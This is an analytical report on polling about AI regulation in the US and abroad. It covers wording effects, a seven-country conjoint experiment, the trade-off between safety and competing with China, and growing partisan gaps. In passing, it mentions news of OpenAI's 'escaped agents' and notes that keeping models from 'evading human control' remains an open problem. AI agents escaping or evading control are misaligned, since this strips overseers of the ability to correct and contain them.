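The main reply to the critics is that pollsters with no campaign to promote also find large majorities for regulation. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a poll of 1,099 adults from March 31 to April 2, 48% wanted AI to be much more regulated and 27% somewhat more regulated. YouGov had people choose from answers that included "no change", instead of asking them to agree with a statement. Quinnipiac also found that 86% favoured independent safety standards. ITIF itself accepts that public anxiety about AI is real.

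This reply works for general support for regulation, which appears under many wordings and sponsors, but it is much weaker for particular laws. Support for SB 1047 ranged from 28% to 62% within a few months, and majority support for "more regulation" does not imply support for any specific bill.

### Pause and extinction questions in 2023

Pollsters tested the effect of wording after technology leaders and researchers signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans supported a pause, depending on the wording, and 19% to 23% opposed one. In April, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, repeated the question in an online poll of 2,444 adults, but removed the detail that more than 1,000 people had signed the letter and added that other technology leaders disagreed. Support was 51% and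 opposition 25%.

Rethink recruited people through Prolific, an opt-in service, and used a statistical model to estimate the views of the adult population. Some of the difference from YouGov could therefore come from the sample, but more people still supported a pause than opposed it when the question was more neutral.

Answers about extinction varied more with the question. When YouGov asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, without giving a time limit, 44% said very or somewhat likely. When Rethink asked about fixed periods, only 9% thought it at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within 50. When people had to choose the single most likely cause of extinction from a list, 4% picked AI and 42% picked nuclear war. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, where people could choose up to three causes, 16% included robots or AI. The increase could reflect two more years of AI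 news or just the extra choices.

Rethink also checked whether people were hiding their fears to avoid looking foolish. It asked them to estimate what percentage of other Americans thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years. The median estimate was 13%, a little above the 9% who said so themselves. Some people may have understated their own fear, or they may have misjudged what others think.

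The largest discrepancy concerned AI in general. In a Monmouth University poll early in 2023, 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 48% in Rethink's survey. Monmouth described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have brought hostile machines to mind, and Rethink offered more answers between good and harm.

Wording does not explain every difference. Monmouth asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, and 55% were in favour. Rethink asked almost the same question about three months later and found 70% in favour. Support for regulation was higher still, at 82%, in the *Harris AI Poll*, conducted for the research organisation MITRE in November 2022, but that question asked people to agree that AI should be regulated "to ensure adequate consumer protection", a goal few would reject.

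Rethink warned that some of these answers might be "pseudo-opinions", made up on the spot. AI was new to most respondents, and 72% said they worried about it little or not at all in daily life. The warning probably applies less now, since the share of Americans who had heard or read a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 47% in June 2025, according to Pew. It still applies to technical proposals that few people have heard of.

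### What people think after hearing the arguments

If support for regulation is a pseudo-opinion, it should weaken once people learn more and hear the case against it. Deliberative polls are one way to test this. Organisers recruit a cross-section of the public, give them balanced information, let them question experts and talk in small groups, and compare their opinions before and after. Citizens' panels work similarly but usually end with joint recommendations.

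The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) tried a simpler version, in which 1,202 adults read information and arguments on their own between July 30 and August 7, 2025. The questionnaire opened with AI's potential benefits, including new life-saving drugs, fewer traffic deaths and trillions of dollars in economic growth, and then presented arguments about regulation. If the opening influenced anyone, it should have made them more favourable to AI.

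The Program for Public Consultation reported that many respondents were persuaded by the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities of both Democrats and Republicans still ended up favouring all five proposals for regulating AI in the United States. A bipartisan majority also favoured an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. Steven Kull, the programme's director, concluded that Americans are wary of government regulation but more wary of AI without constraints.

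This is better evidence of considered support than a one-line question provides, because people endorsed the proposals after hearing the main objection to them. But they did not have to defend their views to anyone who disagreed, as participants in a deliberative poll do. They also heard only the arguments the researchers chose, whereas a real campaign would repeat the most effective arguments for months.

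## Polls and experiments that set safety against other goals

People who would give up years of economic growth for AI safety can tell a pollster that they favour safety standards, but so can people who would give up nothing. To tell them apart, researchers have to make respondents choose between safety and something else they might want. So far, researchers have usually set safety against innovation or the lead over China, and hardly ever against a stated loss of money or time.

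### How a conjoint experiment works

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between packages whose features vary at random, and their choices show how much each feature matters to them. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

They described each proposal for regulating AI by three features, with two versions of each. Its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible proposals. The survey software drew two different ones at random and showed them side by side, for example:

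| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops it | Technology firms | Government authorities |
| Where it applies | National level | International level |

Respondents compared three pairs of proposals about AI in the workplace, three about AI in policing and three about AI in warfare. For each pair, they picked the proposal they preferred and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Before each set of three, they read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that area. Each person made nine choices, for a total of about 128,000.

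A single choice reveals little, because someone who picks Proposal 1 above may care about safety or may just distrust the government. But because the software assigned the features at random, safety proposals and innovation proposals had, on average, the same mix of developers and the same reach. If people chose safety proposals more often, the purpose must be the reason. Lundgren and Tallberg therefore calculated how often people chose proposals with a given feature. This figure is called a marginal mean, and it is 50% for a feature that makes no difference.

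### What people chose in seven countries

Safety made by far the largest difference. People chose about 56% of the safety proposals they saw and 44% of the innovation proposals, a gap of 12 percentage points. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but those gaps were about a quarter as large.

The 12-point gap understates how people chose when the two aims competed directly. In three-sevenths of the possible pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so a safety proposal could lose only to another safety proposal. Those pairs pull the average towards 50%. If x is the share who chose safety when the aims differed, then

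0.56 = 3/7 × 0.50 + 4/7 × x,

which gives x ≈ 0.605. When one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, people chose safety about 60% of the time.

That figure is a share of choices, and two very different publics could produce it. Nearly everyone might lean mildly towards safety and pick it in six pairs out of ten, depending on what else is in the package. Or the public might be deeply divided, with 60% of people always picking safety and 40% never picking it.

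Comparisons between groups give some reason to doubt that the public is split into two political camps. Lundgren and Tallberg placed people on a left-right scale using three questions, on income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government. Ideology made no difference to what people chose, although the researchers had predicted that people on the left would favour government rules more than people on the right would. People who saw AI as risky, thought its consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them personally had a stronger preference for safety.

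This suggests that disagreement about AI rules is not simply the old argument about the size of government. There could still be a party gap among Americans, since the comparison combined seven countries and measured economic views rather than party loyalty.

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job leaned somewhat less towards safety and more towards government authority than everyone else did. The comparison was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not predicted the result, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

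The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If Chinese respondents had no preference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed in about 7 of every 100 such surveys, and researchers usually require fewer than 5. The result is weak evidence of a preference for safety in China, and it doesn't show that people there are indifferent.

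Yet China, the UK and the United States were the three countries with the highest support for regulating AI in general. People who support "regulation" can evidently mean quite different things by it. Every feature, including the less popular one in each pair, also had an average rating above the midpoint of the scale. People who preferred a safety rule generally did not reject a rule meant to promote innovation.

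Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that America's emphasis on innovation, industry leadership and national flexibility is the approach least consistent with what people want, even among Americans. Their American results support this conclusion on innovation and industry leadership, but not on national flexibility, because American respondents showed no clear preference between national and international rules.

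The sample came from online panels run by the survey company Dynata, with quotas for age, gender and education, so it probably represents internet users in India or South Africa better than those countries as a whole. A more important limit is that respondents chose between proposals without being told how much faster medicine or wages would improve with stronger innovation, or what anyone would lose with stronger safety. The experiment therefore shows which aim people put first, but not how much of one they would give up for the other.

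### Support for a ban depends on the alternative

In its June 2026 poll of likely voters, the AI Policy Institute described three approaches to advanced AI and asked people to choose between two at a time. Under "no regulation", AI systems would face no requirements, and users would bear all responsibility for illegal activity. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to meet safety and security standards for their most advanced models. Under a "ban", it would be illegal "for the time being" to build systems more powerful than today's, until research had proved them safe.

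| Choice | Chose the first option | Chose the second option |
|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Standards or a temporary ban | 66% | 21% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with AI rules | 38% | 47% |

Voters' support for banning more powerful AI depended on the alternative they were offered. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban, but when it was standards, 21% of the same respondents chose an identically worded ban. Advocates and opponents of a ban could therefore each truthfully cite a figure that favors their side. At least 42% of respondents chose the ban over no regulation but did not choose it when the alternative was standards.

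People always support a measure in comparison with something, so neither number is the real level of support. In a forced choice the pollster states the alternative, but when people are only asked whether they support or oppose a ban, they have to imagine it. Some will picture companies doing as they like and others will picture sensible rules, and readers can't tell from the result how many pictured each. The 2023 majorities for a six-month pause may therefore have included many people who wanted a pause only because they saw no other option.

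Support for banning data centres locally also fell, by 19 points, when the alternative came with AI rules covering safety, security, transparency and help for workers. Opponents of data centres in Quinnipiac's March poll chose electricity costs as their reason most often, but none of those rules would lower an electricity bill. Some of the opposition may therefore be to AI itself, or some respondents may have picked whichever option sounded more responsible. November's local ballot measures on data centres also let voters choose only between options someone else wrote.

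The institute itself is not always careful to say which alternatives voters were offered. It reports that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans would "accept" a local data centre with guardrails. Those figures can't come from the question that paired such a data centre with a ban, because only 47% of all voters preferred the data centre. They fit the remaining pairing, in which 73% chose a data centre with rules, 6% chose one without, and voters could not choose to refuse the data centre.

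### How fair the institute's choices were

The institute describes its central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached". Several items in the survey do this, but the full wording in its AI Policy Institute toplines shows that the choices between standards, a ban and no regulation do not. The description of standards mentions no drawback, such as slower progress or higher prices. It also includes a requirement that models have guardrails preventing them from "evading human control", although the institute notes in its own report that researchers still regard reliable shutdown as an open problem. Voters could choose standards because they seemed to offer the protection of a ban without the loss of better AI, without being told that this might be impossible.

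Earlier questions may also have influenced the answers. Going by the order in the toplines, respondents had read several descriptions of bioweapons and nuclear attacks and answered three questions about keeping AI under control before they reached these choices.

The majorities were smaller when the institute presented a better case against regulation. Its question about government testing focused on national security included the criticism that testing could give officials too much influence over private companies and slow American AI, and 59% supported the testing while 23% opposed it. When people chose between required and voluntary review, 65% wanted it required and 22% voluntary. These are still large majorities, and they are probably a better guide to opinion than the 78% to 8% result, since few people in politics defend having no rules at all.

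The institute's advocacy also matters here, because it would welcome a finding that people prefer standards to either stopping AI or leaving companies alone. In TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition*, the institute's director, Daniel Colson, said in 2024 that people overwhelmingly wanted a "third path" between the two. In AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network calls for AI legislation "now" based on the polling. The institute's respondents also came from opt-in panels.

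These problems cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the difference between them. A skewed sample could make support for a ban too high or too low, but the same sample answered both questions. Biased wording of the ban couldn't explain why support for it fell from 63% to 21%, since the wording didn't change. But the size of the fall depends on how attractive the institute made standards sound.

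### The rivalry with China

In American politics, the most common objection to strict AI rules is that they would let China win. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, attributes versions of this argument to President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House adviser David Sacks. Polls that set safety against losing to China present a more serious tradeoff than polls that set it against "innovation", a vague term.

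When people rate goals one at a time, they rate safety as more important than competing with China. In AP-NORC's September poll, as the Los Angeles Times reported, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half thought the same about competing with China. Most Americans attach some value to leading the world in AI, but far fewer feel strongly about it. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked in June how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 22% said extremely important, 21% very, 34% somewhat, and 22% not too or not at all important.

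Several pollsters have asked people to choose between AI safety and other goals. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over the four days ending September 20, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% said it was more important for the country to ensure that AI is developed safely and responsibly, while 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported about the same margin in a December 2025 poll of registered voters.

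Politico's poll, conducted a few days before the Reuters poll ended, found less agreement. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. Both the pause and continue options included a reason, according to a fuller account in the Ukrainian outlet Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026).

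| Poll | The cautious option | The competing option | Cautious | Competing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach, to manage potential risks to the US | Rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Reuters and Ipsos, September 2026 | Ensure that AI is developed safely and responsibly | Stay ahead of the rest of the world on AI | 73% | 23% |
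| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Review advanced models for serious risks before release | Avoid new review requirements and help American companies develop AI quickly | 69% | 19% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause, because AI is already advanced enough | Continue towards more powerful models, because they would greatly benefit humanity | 48% | 31% |

Majorities for caution are largest on the questions where people give up the least by choosing it. Reuters and Ipsos asked which goal was more important, and a person can put safety first while still expecting the United States to stay ahead. They might even believe that careful development is how a country stays ahead. Fox News described caution as a way of managing risks to the United States, so patriotic respondents had a reason to choose either answer. The AI Policy Institute went further in its 2024 poll for TIME, where the careful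 option involved keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. In that poll, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred the careful option to moving as fast as possible.

Reuters and Ipsos also asked about slowing AI development, which 55% of respondents thought would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while about a third were unsure or did not answer. The gap was much smaller in Politico's poll, where 48% supported a pause and 31% supported continuing. The questions' wording could explain this, since a pause is more drastic than a slowdown and Politico reminded people of what they might gain from better AI.

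Some accounts made the Politico result sound more decisive than it was. The Blaze, a conservative outlet, wrote that the American people were "on board" with pacing AI. On the left, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quoted the more accurate "nearly half". Among 2024 Trump voters, 44% wanted a pause and 40% wanted to continue, compared with 58% and 28% among those on the other side.

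### Whether people would accept falling behind

Politico then asked about a tradeoff, that the United States might fall behind other countries, and Goddard reported a split on this question. According to Irtafax, nearly half of Trump voters, though not a majority, thought the country should not give up its lead even if keeping it meant taking risks.

Change Research asked about a similar trade-off and got a more cautious answer. In April 2026 it asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping the lead over China. A majority chose stricter rules, even at the risk of losing the lead. Support was lower among Republicans than Democrats, but Swartz reports that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, even with that risk stated. In March 2025 the firm had found majority support for stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive.

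Both results may be right, because Change Research asked about rules and Politico asked about slowing down. A person can believe that good rules would barely slow AI development, but a slowdown does so by definition. The time between the polls is a less likely explanation. By September, Americans had heard about OpenAI's escaped agents and the warnings from Anthropic's staff, which should have made Politico's respondents more willing to slow down than those in April. But they had also heard President Trump reject a slowdown because he wanted America to lead, which may have made some of his voters less willing.

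Americans seem to agree on AI safety as long as the United States can also keep its lead in AI. Large majorities rank safety above the lead, and a majority may accept strict rules that put the lead at risk. But no similar majority has accepted slowing down and perhaps falling behind.

### Wanting to slow down and stay ahead

In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults, conducted from September 16 to 18, most thought the United States needed to develop AI to be competitive and had to do so faster than China. They also wanted AI development to slow down, though not to stop. In a Quinnipiac University Poll, some people chose to stop development, but only temporarily.

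The AI Policy Institute's respondents similarly preferred, by 69% to 19%, that the government focus on reviewing advanced models for safety rather than on helping companies move quickly. By 71% to 17%, they also prioritized keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage" over giving developers the freedom to innovate. Campaigners for safety and campaigners for beating China could therefore each cite a majority of about 70% from the same 1,007 people. But both questions set these goals against the freedom of AI companies, and respondents never had to choose between the goals themselves.

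Someone could consistently want to slow AI development and stay ahead if they thought the United States had a comfortable lead and could give up part of it. But few Americans think the United States is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that only 12% thought the United States was more advanced in AI than China, while 36% thought China was more advanced, 18% thought they were about equal and 33% were not sure. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think the United States was ahead, but only 17% of them did.

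The two wishes would also be compatible if other countries slowed down at the same time, which would take some kind of international agreement. Americans are much less united on working with other countries than on putting safety first. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports on a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, in which 80% thought regulation should put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, including 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans. Only 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on regulation, while 49% wanted it to act independently.

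The AI Policy Institute found more support for cooperation, with 55% in favour of working with other countries on shared safety standards and 26% opposed. Among Republicans, 49% were in favour and 33% opposed. The question compared such standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation, but it also included a warning that China would carry on without restrictions. Some of the difference from the Fox News result probably comes from the answer choices. The institute let people say they were not sure, while Fox News set cooperation against acting independently, which has its own appeal.

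Pew's question on leadership divides the parties too, with 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats calling it extremely or very important for the United States to lead. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate with other countries and six in ten Republicans wanted to act alone. None of the questions about safety, standards or pauses had a majority of Democrats on one side and a majority of Republicans on the other.

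## Democrats and Republicans in repeated polls

A pollster has to ask the same question for years to see whether the parties are moving apart. Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement over AI since 2021. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the share in each party who were more concerned than excited, counting independents who lean toward a party as members.

| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans |
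|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% | −14 |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% | −13 |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% | −9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% | +1 |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% | +7 |

Between 2022 and 2023, concern rose by 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats, so the gap between them hardly changed. After 2023, concern rose by 10 points among Democrats and fell by 10 among Republicans, which kept the national figure almost level.

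Most of the change since 2023 came from the parties' ideological wings. Concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while concern among moderates in both parties did not change significantly. If the moderates hadn't changed at all, liberals would have to make up 56% of Democrats (10/18) and conservatives 71% of Republicans (10/14) to produce the 10-point changes in the table. Those shares are close to what surveys of ideology usually find, so liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans can account for nearly all of the change.

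The share of Republicans who were more excited than concerned about AI barely changed, from 9% in 2023 to 10% in 2026, while the share who felt both equally grew from 31% to 40%. Among Democrats, the share who were more excited fell from 21% in 2021 to 9% in 2026. Democrats and Republicans now differ mainly in whether their concern outweighs their excitement or equals it.

### Why the parties matched in 2025

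Republicans and Democrats reported nearly identical levels of concern in 2025 because Republican concern had been falling while Democratic concern rose, and Pew polled them as the two trends crossed. Anderson and Bishop (2025) described both trends in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* and called the result a "notable shift". The shares did not stay close together in 2026, as they should have if the parties had settled on a common view.

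Despite their agreement in 2025, Republicans and Democrats differed on whom they trusted to regulate AI. In a separate Pew survey that March, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate it effectively. Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union (54%) than their own country, while a third of Republicans trusted the EU. Majorities of both parties distrusted China.

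Chance cannot explain the whole reversal. Pew's June 2025 sample of 5,023 adults probably included about 2,300 people from each party, which gives a margin of error of about 3 points on the gap between the parties, before adjusting for weighting. If samples in other years were of similar size, the margin of error on the change in the gap between two years is about 4 points, or perhaps 5 or 6 after weighting. The 20-point swing since 2023 is far larger than that. The 6-point change between 2025 and 2026 is close to the margin of error and would be weak evidence without the earlier years.

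Pew groups people by the party they favour at the time of each poll, so the table would change if some worried Republicans became Democrats, even if nobody changed their mind about AI. Larger samples would not fix this. Few people switch parties within three years, so switching probably explains only a small part of the swing.

On two other repeated questions, the left also became more worried, while the right barely changed. The share of Democrats who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over 20 years rose from 58% in 2024 to 75% in 2026, while the share of Republicans went from 70% to 68%. YouGov found that concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Only Pew's broader question about concern and excitement shows the right becoming less concerned.

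### Gaps from 5 to 24 points in one year

The AI Policy Institute's main safety questions show party gaps of only 2 to 6 points, but other polls from 2026 suggest that party matters a good deal. AP-NORC found a 22-point gap in September on whether AI is developing too quickly. YouGov asked a similar question in early May (YouGov, 2026) and another version about three weeks later (YouGov, 2026). In September, YouGov also asked how serious the risks of AI are. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked in both of its rounds whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

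| Pollster and dates in 2026 | Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| Pew Research Center, June 22–28 | More concerned than excited | 56% | 49% | 7 |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | AI development is moving too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| Labow (AP-NORC), September 24–28 | AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | 22 |
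| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June 16–July 19 | Government has done too little | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, February 17–March 20 | Government has done too little | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| YouGov, September 18–21 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |

Three explanations are worth testing. People may be judging their own party's government instead of AI, the parties may differ in how strongly they feel rather than in which side they take, or the pollsters may have reached different kinds of people.

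### Loyalty to the party in power

The best evidence for party loyalty comes from questions that Pew asked before and after Donald Trump returned to the White House. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 about their confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. According to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), the share of Republicans with little or no confidence fell from 70% in 2024, when Joe Biden was president, to 61% in 2026. Among Democrats, it rose from 54% to 74%.

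The gap between the parties went from 16 points in one direction to 13 points in the other. If people had been answering from a fixed belief about whether governments can regulate technology, a new president should not have reversed the gap. Party loyalty may not fully explain the change. The new administration also favoured deregulation, so a Democrat who wants strict rules could reasonably lose confidence in it.

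The Annenberg Public Policy Center measured loyalty more directly in its spring survey by asking whether Kamala Harris, the Democrat whom Trump defeated in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than him in eight policy areas. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better on AI regulation. That 65-point gap is nearly three times as large as the gap in the same survey on whether the government had done too little. Naming the two leaders evidently led respondents to treat a question about AI as a question about Trump, and the words "the government" may have had a weaker version of the same effect.

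Polls that YouGov ran for CBS News fit this pattern. In May, CBS News (2026) reported that most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would ensure proper use of AI, while Republicans were divided. The September poll asked mostly about AI itself, and CBS News found that views "don't closely follow age or partisanship". People's general outlook was more closely related to whether they expected AI to take jobs.

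But Annenberg's 24-point gap could also come from an older disagreement about regulation in general. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), which used surveys from 2022 and 2023, under a Democratic president, found that Republican officials supported government regulation less than Democratic officials did. The two groups also differed more on policy than on AI's likely effects. Either reluctance to regulate or loyalty to Trump would lead a Republican to say in 2026 that the government had done enough. Unless Annenberg had asked the same question during Biden's presidency, nobody can tell how much each contributes to the gap.

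Loyalty also doesn't directly explain the gaps on whether AI is developing too quickly or poses very serious risks, since neither answer mentions the government. It could matter indirectly, because Trump had publicly opposed slowing AI development and some Republicans may have taken "too quickly" as a criticism of him.

### Ratings of AI companies

Confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly has also become more partisan. Pew Research Center found that 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no such confidence in 2024. In 2026, the figures were 53% for Republicans and 65% for Democrats. The national figure was 59% in both years, so the parties moved apart without changing the average, as they did on concern about AI in daily life.

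The Axios Harris ranking of company reputations shows a similar change for OpenAI, whose score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026 (Axios, 2026). The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. For comparison, the average gap for the ten best-rated companies was 2.3 points (The Harris Poll, *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings*, 2026).

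These figures are points on a reputation score, not percentages of people. Harris calculated the scores by asking 18,523 Americans in February and March to rate three companies they knew on seven aspects of reputation (Axios, 2026). Each company's score comes from about 325 people, perhaps 130 from each party. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the party gap for one company has a margin of error of about 5 points. OpenAI's 12-point gap is therefore probably real, but where the measured gap is 1 point, the true gap could be anything from small to moderate. Harris also revised its scoring in 2026, but this changed company scores by only 0.1 points on average, so it is unlikely to have created the OpenAI gap.

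The Washington Times (2026) treated the scores as percentages and wrote that Democrats had "almost no favorable view" of AI companies. The ranking does not support that, because Democrats and Republicans both rated Anthropic favorably. The company entered the ranking for the first time in 2026 and came 15th of 100, with a party gap of 1 point, although it had clashed with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its technology.

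Republicans may already be losing trust in how businesses use AI. Gallup found that the share who trusted businesses some or a lot to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026. Republicans were still the most trusting group, but their trust fell more than that of Democrats or independents, which brought them closer to both. Pew compared 2024 with 2026, so both results can be right if Republican trust rose after the election and then slipped.

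### Strength of feeling

How divided the parties appear depends partly on which answers a pollster counts as worry. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) counted everyone who rated AI as somewhat, mostly or very risky for society, and got 85.2% of Democrats and 84.2% of Republicans. YouGov's September summary counted only those who thought the risks "very serious", and got 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans.

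A simple model shows how much of that contrast could come from where a poll draws the line between answers. In the model, worry follows a bell curve of the same width in each party, and people answer "very serious" if their worry passes a certain threshold. For 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans to pass it, the Democratic curve must be centred about 0.63 standard deviations higher. If the threshold were lowered until 84% of Republicans passed, about 95% of Democrats would pass too, and the gap would shrink from 24 points to 11 without any change in how worried people were.

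Differences in strength of feeling can therefore account for more than half of a large gap when nearly everyone is on the same side. Ignoring those differences still leaves a gap larger than the single point that Wisconsin found, so the wording or timing of the two surveys must also have mattered.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center published every answer by party. Across its 13 areas of life, Democrats were on average about 11 points more likely than Republicans to expect a negative impact. Almost all of that difference came from "very negative" answers, which Democrats were also about 11 points more likely to give. The two parties chose "somewhat negative" about equally often. On privacy, 49% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans chose "very negative", while 24% and 26% chose "somewhat negative".

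Combining mild and strong answers did not shrink the party gap in Annenberg's polling, however, because in most areas only about half of the public gave a negative answer, which left room for the parties to differ. Combining them makes Democrats and Republicans look alike mainly on questions where large majorities of both parties are worried.

AP-NORC's September poll is a cleaner test because the same 2,140 people answered all of its questions. The parties agreed on human control and protecting workers, but this is weak evidence by itself, because so many adults gave both a high priority that there was little room for a gap. Labow reports that the parties also agreed on the importance of promoting innovation. That agreement is stronger evidence because, according to the Los Angeles Times, only about half of adults rated innovation highly, so there was room for a large gap.

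Kelly Opp of Albuquerque, a Republican the paper interviewed, worried that people would overuse AI and lose personal connections, but said "the speed doesn't really bother me". Someone like her would count as worried on a poll question about overuse and unworried on one about speed.

### Old disputes in new questions

Democrats and Republicans did disagree on two AP-NORC priorities, environmental harm and competition with other countries, but both were political issues long before AI. Of the 13 areas in Annenberg's survey, the parties differed most on environmental protection, where 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to do harm. On medical research, which has no such political history, 17% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans expected harm.

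Democrats and Republicans differ widely on older issues in Gallup's yearly question about national worries. According to FOX 9's *Gallup poll*, 67% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans were highly worried about the environment, as were 77% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans about the distribution of income and wealth. Answers to poll questions about AI and pollution, or AI and inequality, are likely to reflect some of that disagreement, whatever people think of AI.

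Democrats and Republicans can also be less divided on an old dispute when the question is about AI. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports on a University of Chicago poll that compared several industries. Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about the environmental impact of every industry, but the difference was smallest for AI, at 13 points.

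### Samples and dates

Sampling method doesn't explain why the gaps vary in size. YouGov's opt-in panel produced both the smallest gap in the table above and one of the two largest, while probability samples produced gaps from 7 points (Pew) to 24 (Annenberg). The definition of a party member doesn't explain it either. YouGov reports independents separately, whereas Annenberg counts those who lean toward a party as members of it. Leaners tend to be less partisan, so leaving them out should widen YouGov's gaps, but in May its gaps were small.

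The sample might matter a great deal in only one comparison, on the speed of AI development, because YouGov and AP-NORC asked nearly the same question and found partisan gaps of 5, 9 and 22 points. If about 500 people from each party took part in YouGov's early May poll, the difference between the 9-point and 22-point gaps has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, and somewhat more after weighting, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

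Nearly all of the difference is among Republicans. The share of Democrats who thought AI was moving too fast was 77%, 71% and 76% in the three polls, while the share of Republicans was 68%, 66% and 54%. The Republican drop could reflect a real change in opinion between May and September, when the argument about slowing AI development intensified and Trump took a side. It could also reflect a difference between the two panels or between the answer options, since about one person in eight in YouGov's second poll gave none of the three answers on speed, compared with almost nobody in AP-NORC's. Only repeating AP-NORC's question with the same method could show which explanation is right.

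Sampling explains less than the other two factors. Party loyalty explains much of the division over the government's performance, and strength of feeling explains why the parties can look united on whether AI is risky but divided on whether its risks are very serious.

### AI beside climate change and immigration

Even the largest of these gaps is modest by the standards of American politics. Pew has asked for a decade how much the federal government should do about global warming. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted it to do more in March 2026, and that the gap has never been less than 51 points. The closest question about AI is Annenberg's on whether the government has done too little, and the latest gap on it was 22 points. A majority of Republicans (58%) wanted more action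 on AI, while most did not want more on climate.

The parties disagree even about what is happening to the climate. NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026) reports that three-quarters of Democrats and 21% of Republicans in the same Pew survey thought human activity was causing climate change. The polls on AI show no comparable split. The closest equivalent is the expectation of job losses, which 75% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans share.

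Strong worry about climate change is also far less common among Republicans than Democrats. In a Gallup poll that the Miami Herald (2026) reported, a majority of Democrats worried a great deal about global warming, but only 6% of Republicans did. In YouGov's September poll, by contrast, 29% of Republicans thought AI's risks were very serious. Republicans worry more than Democrats about illegal immigration, with 55% of Republicans and 17% of Democrats highly worried, according to FOX 9's account of Gallup's figures.

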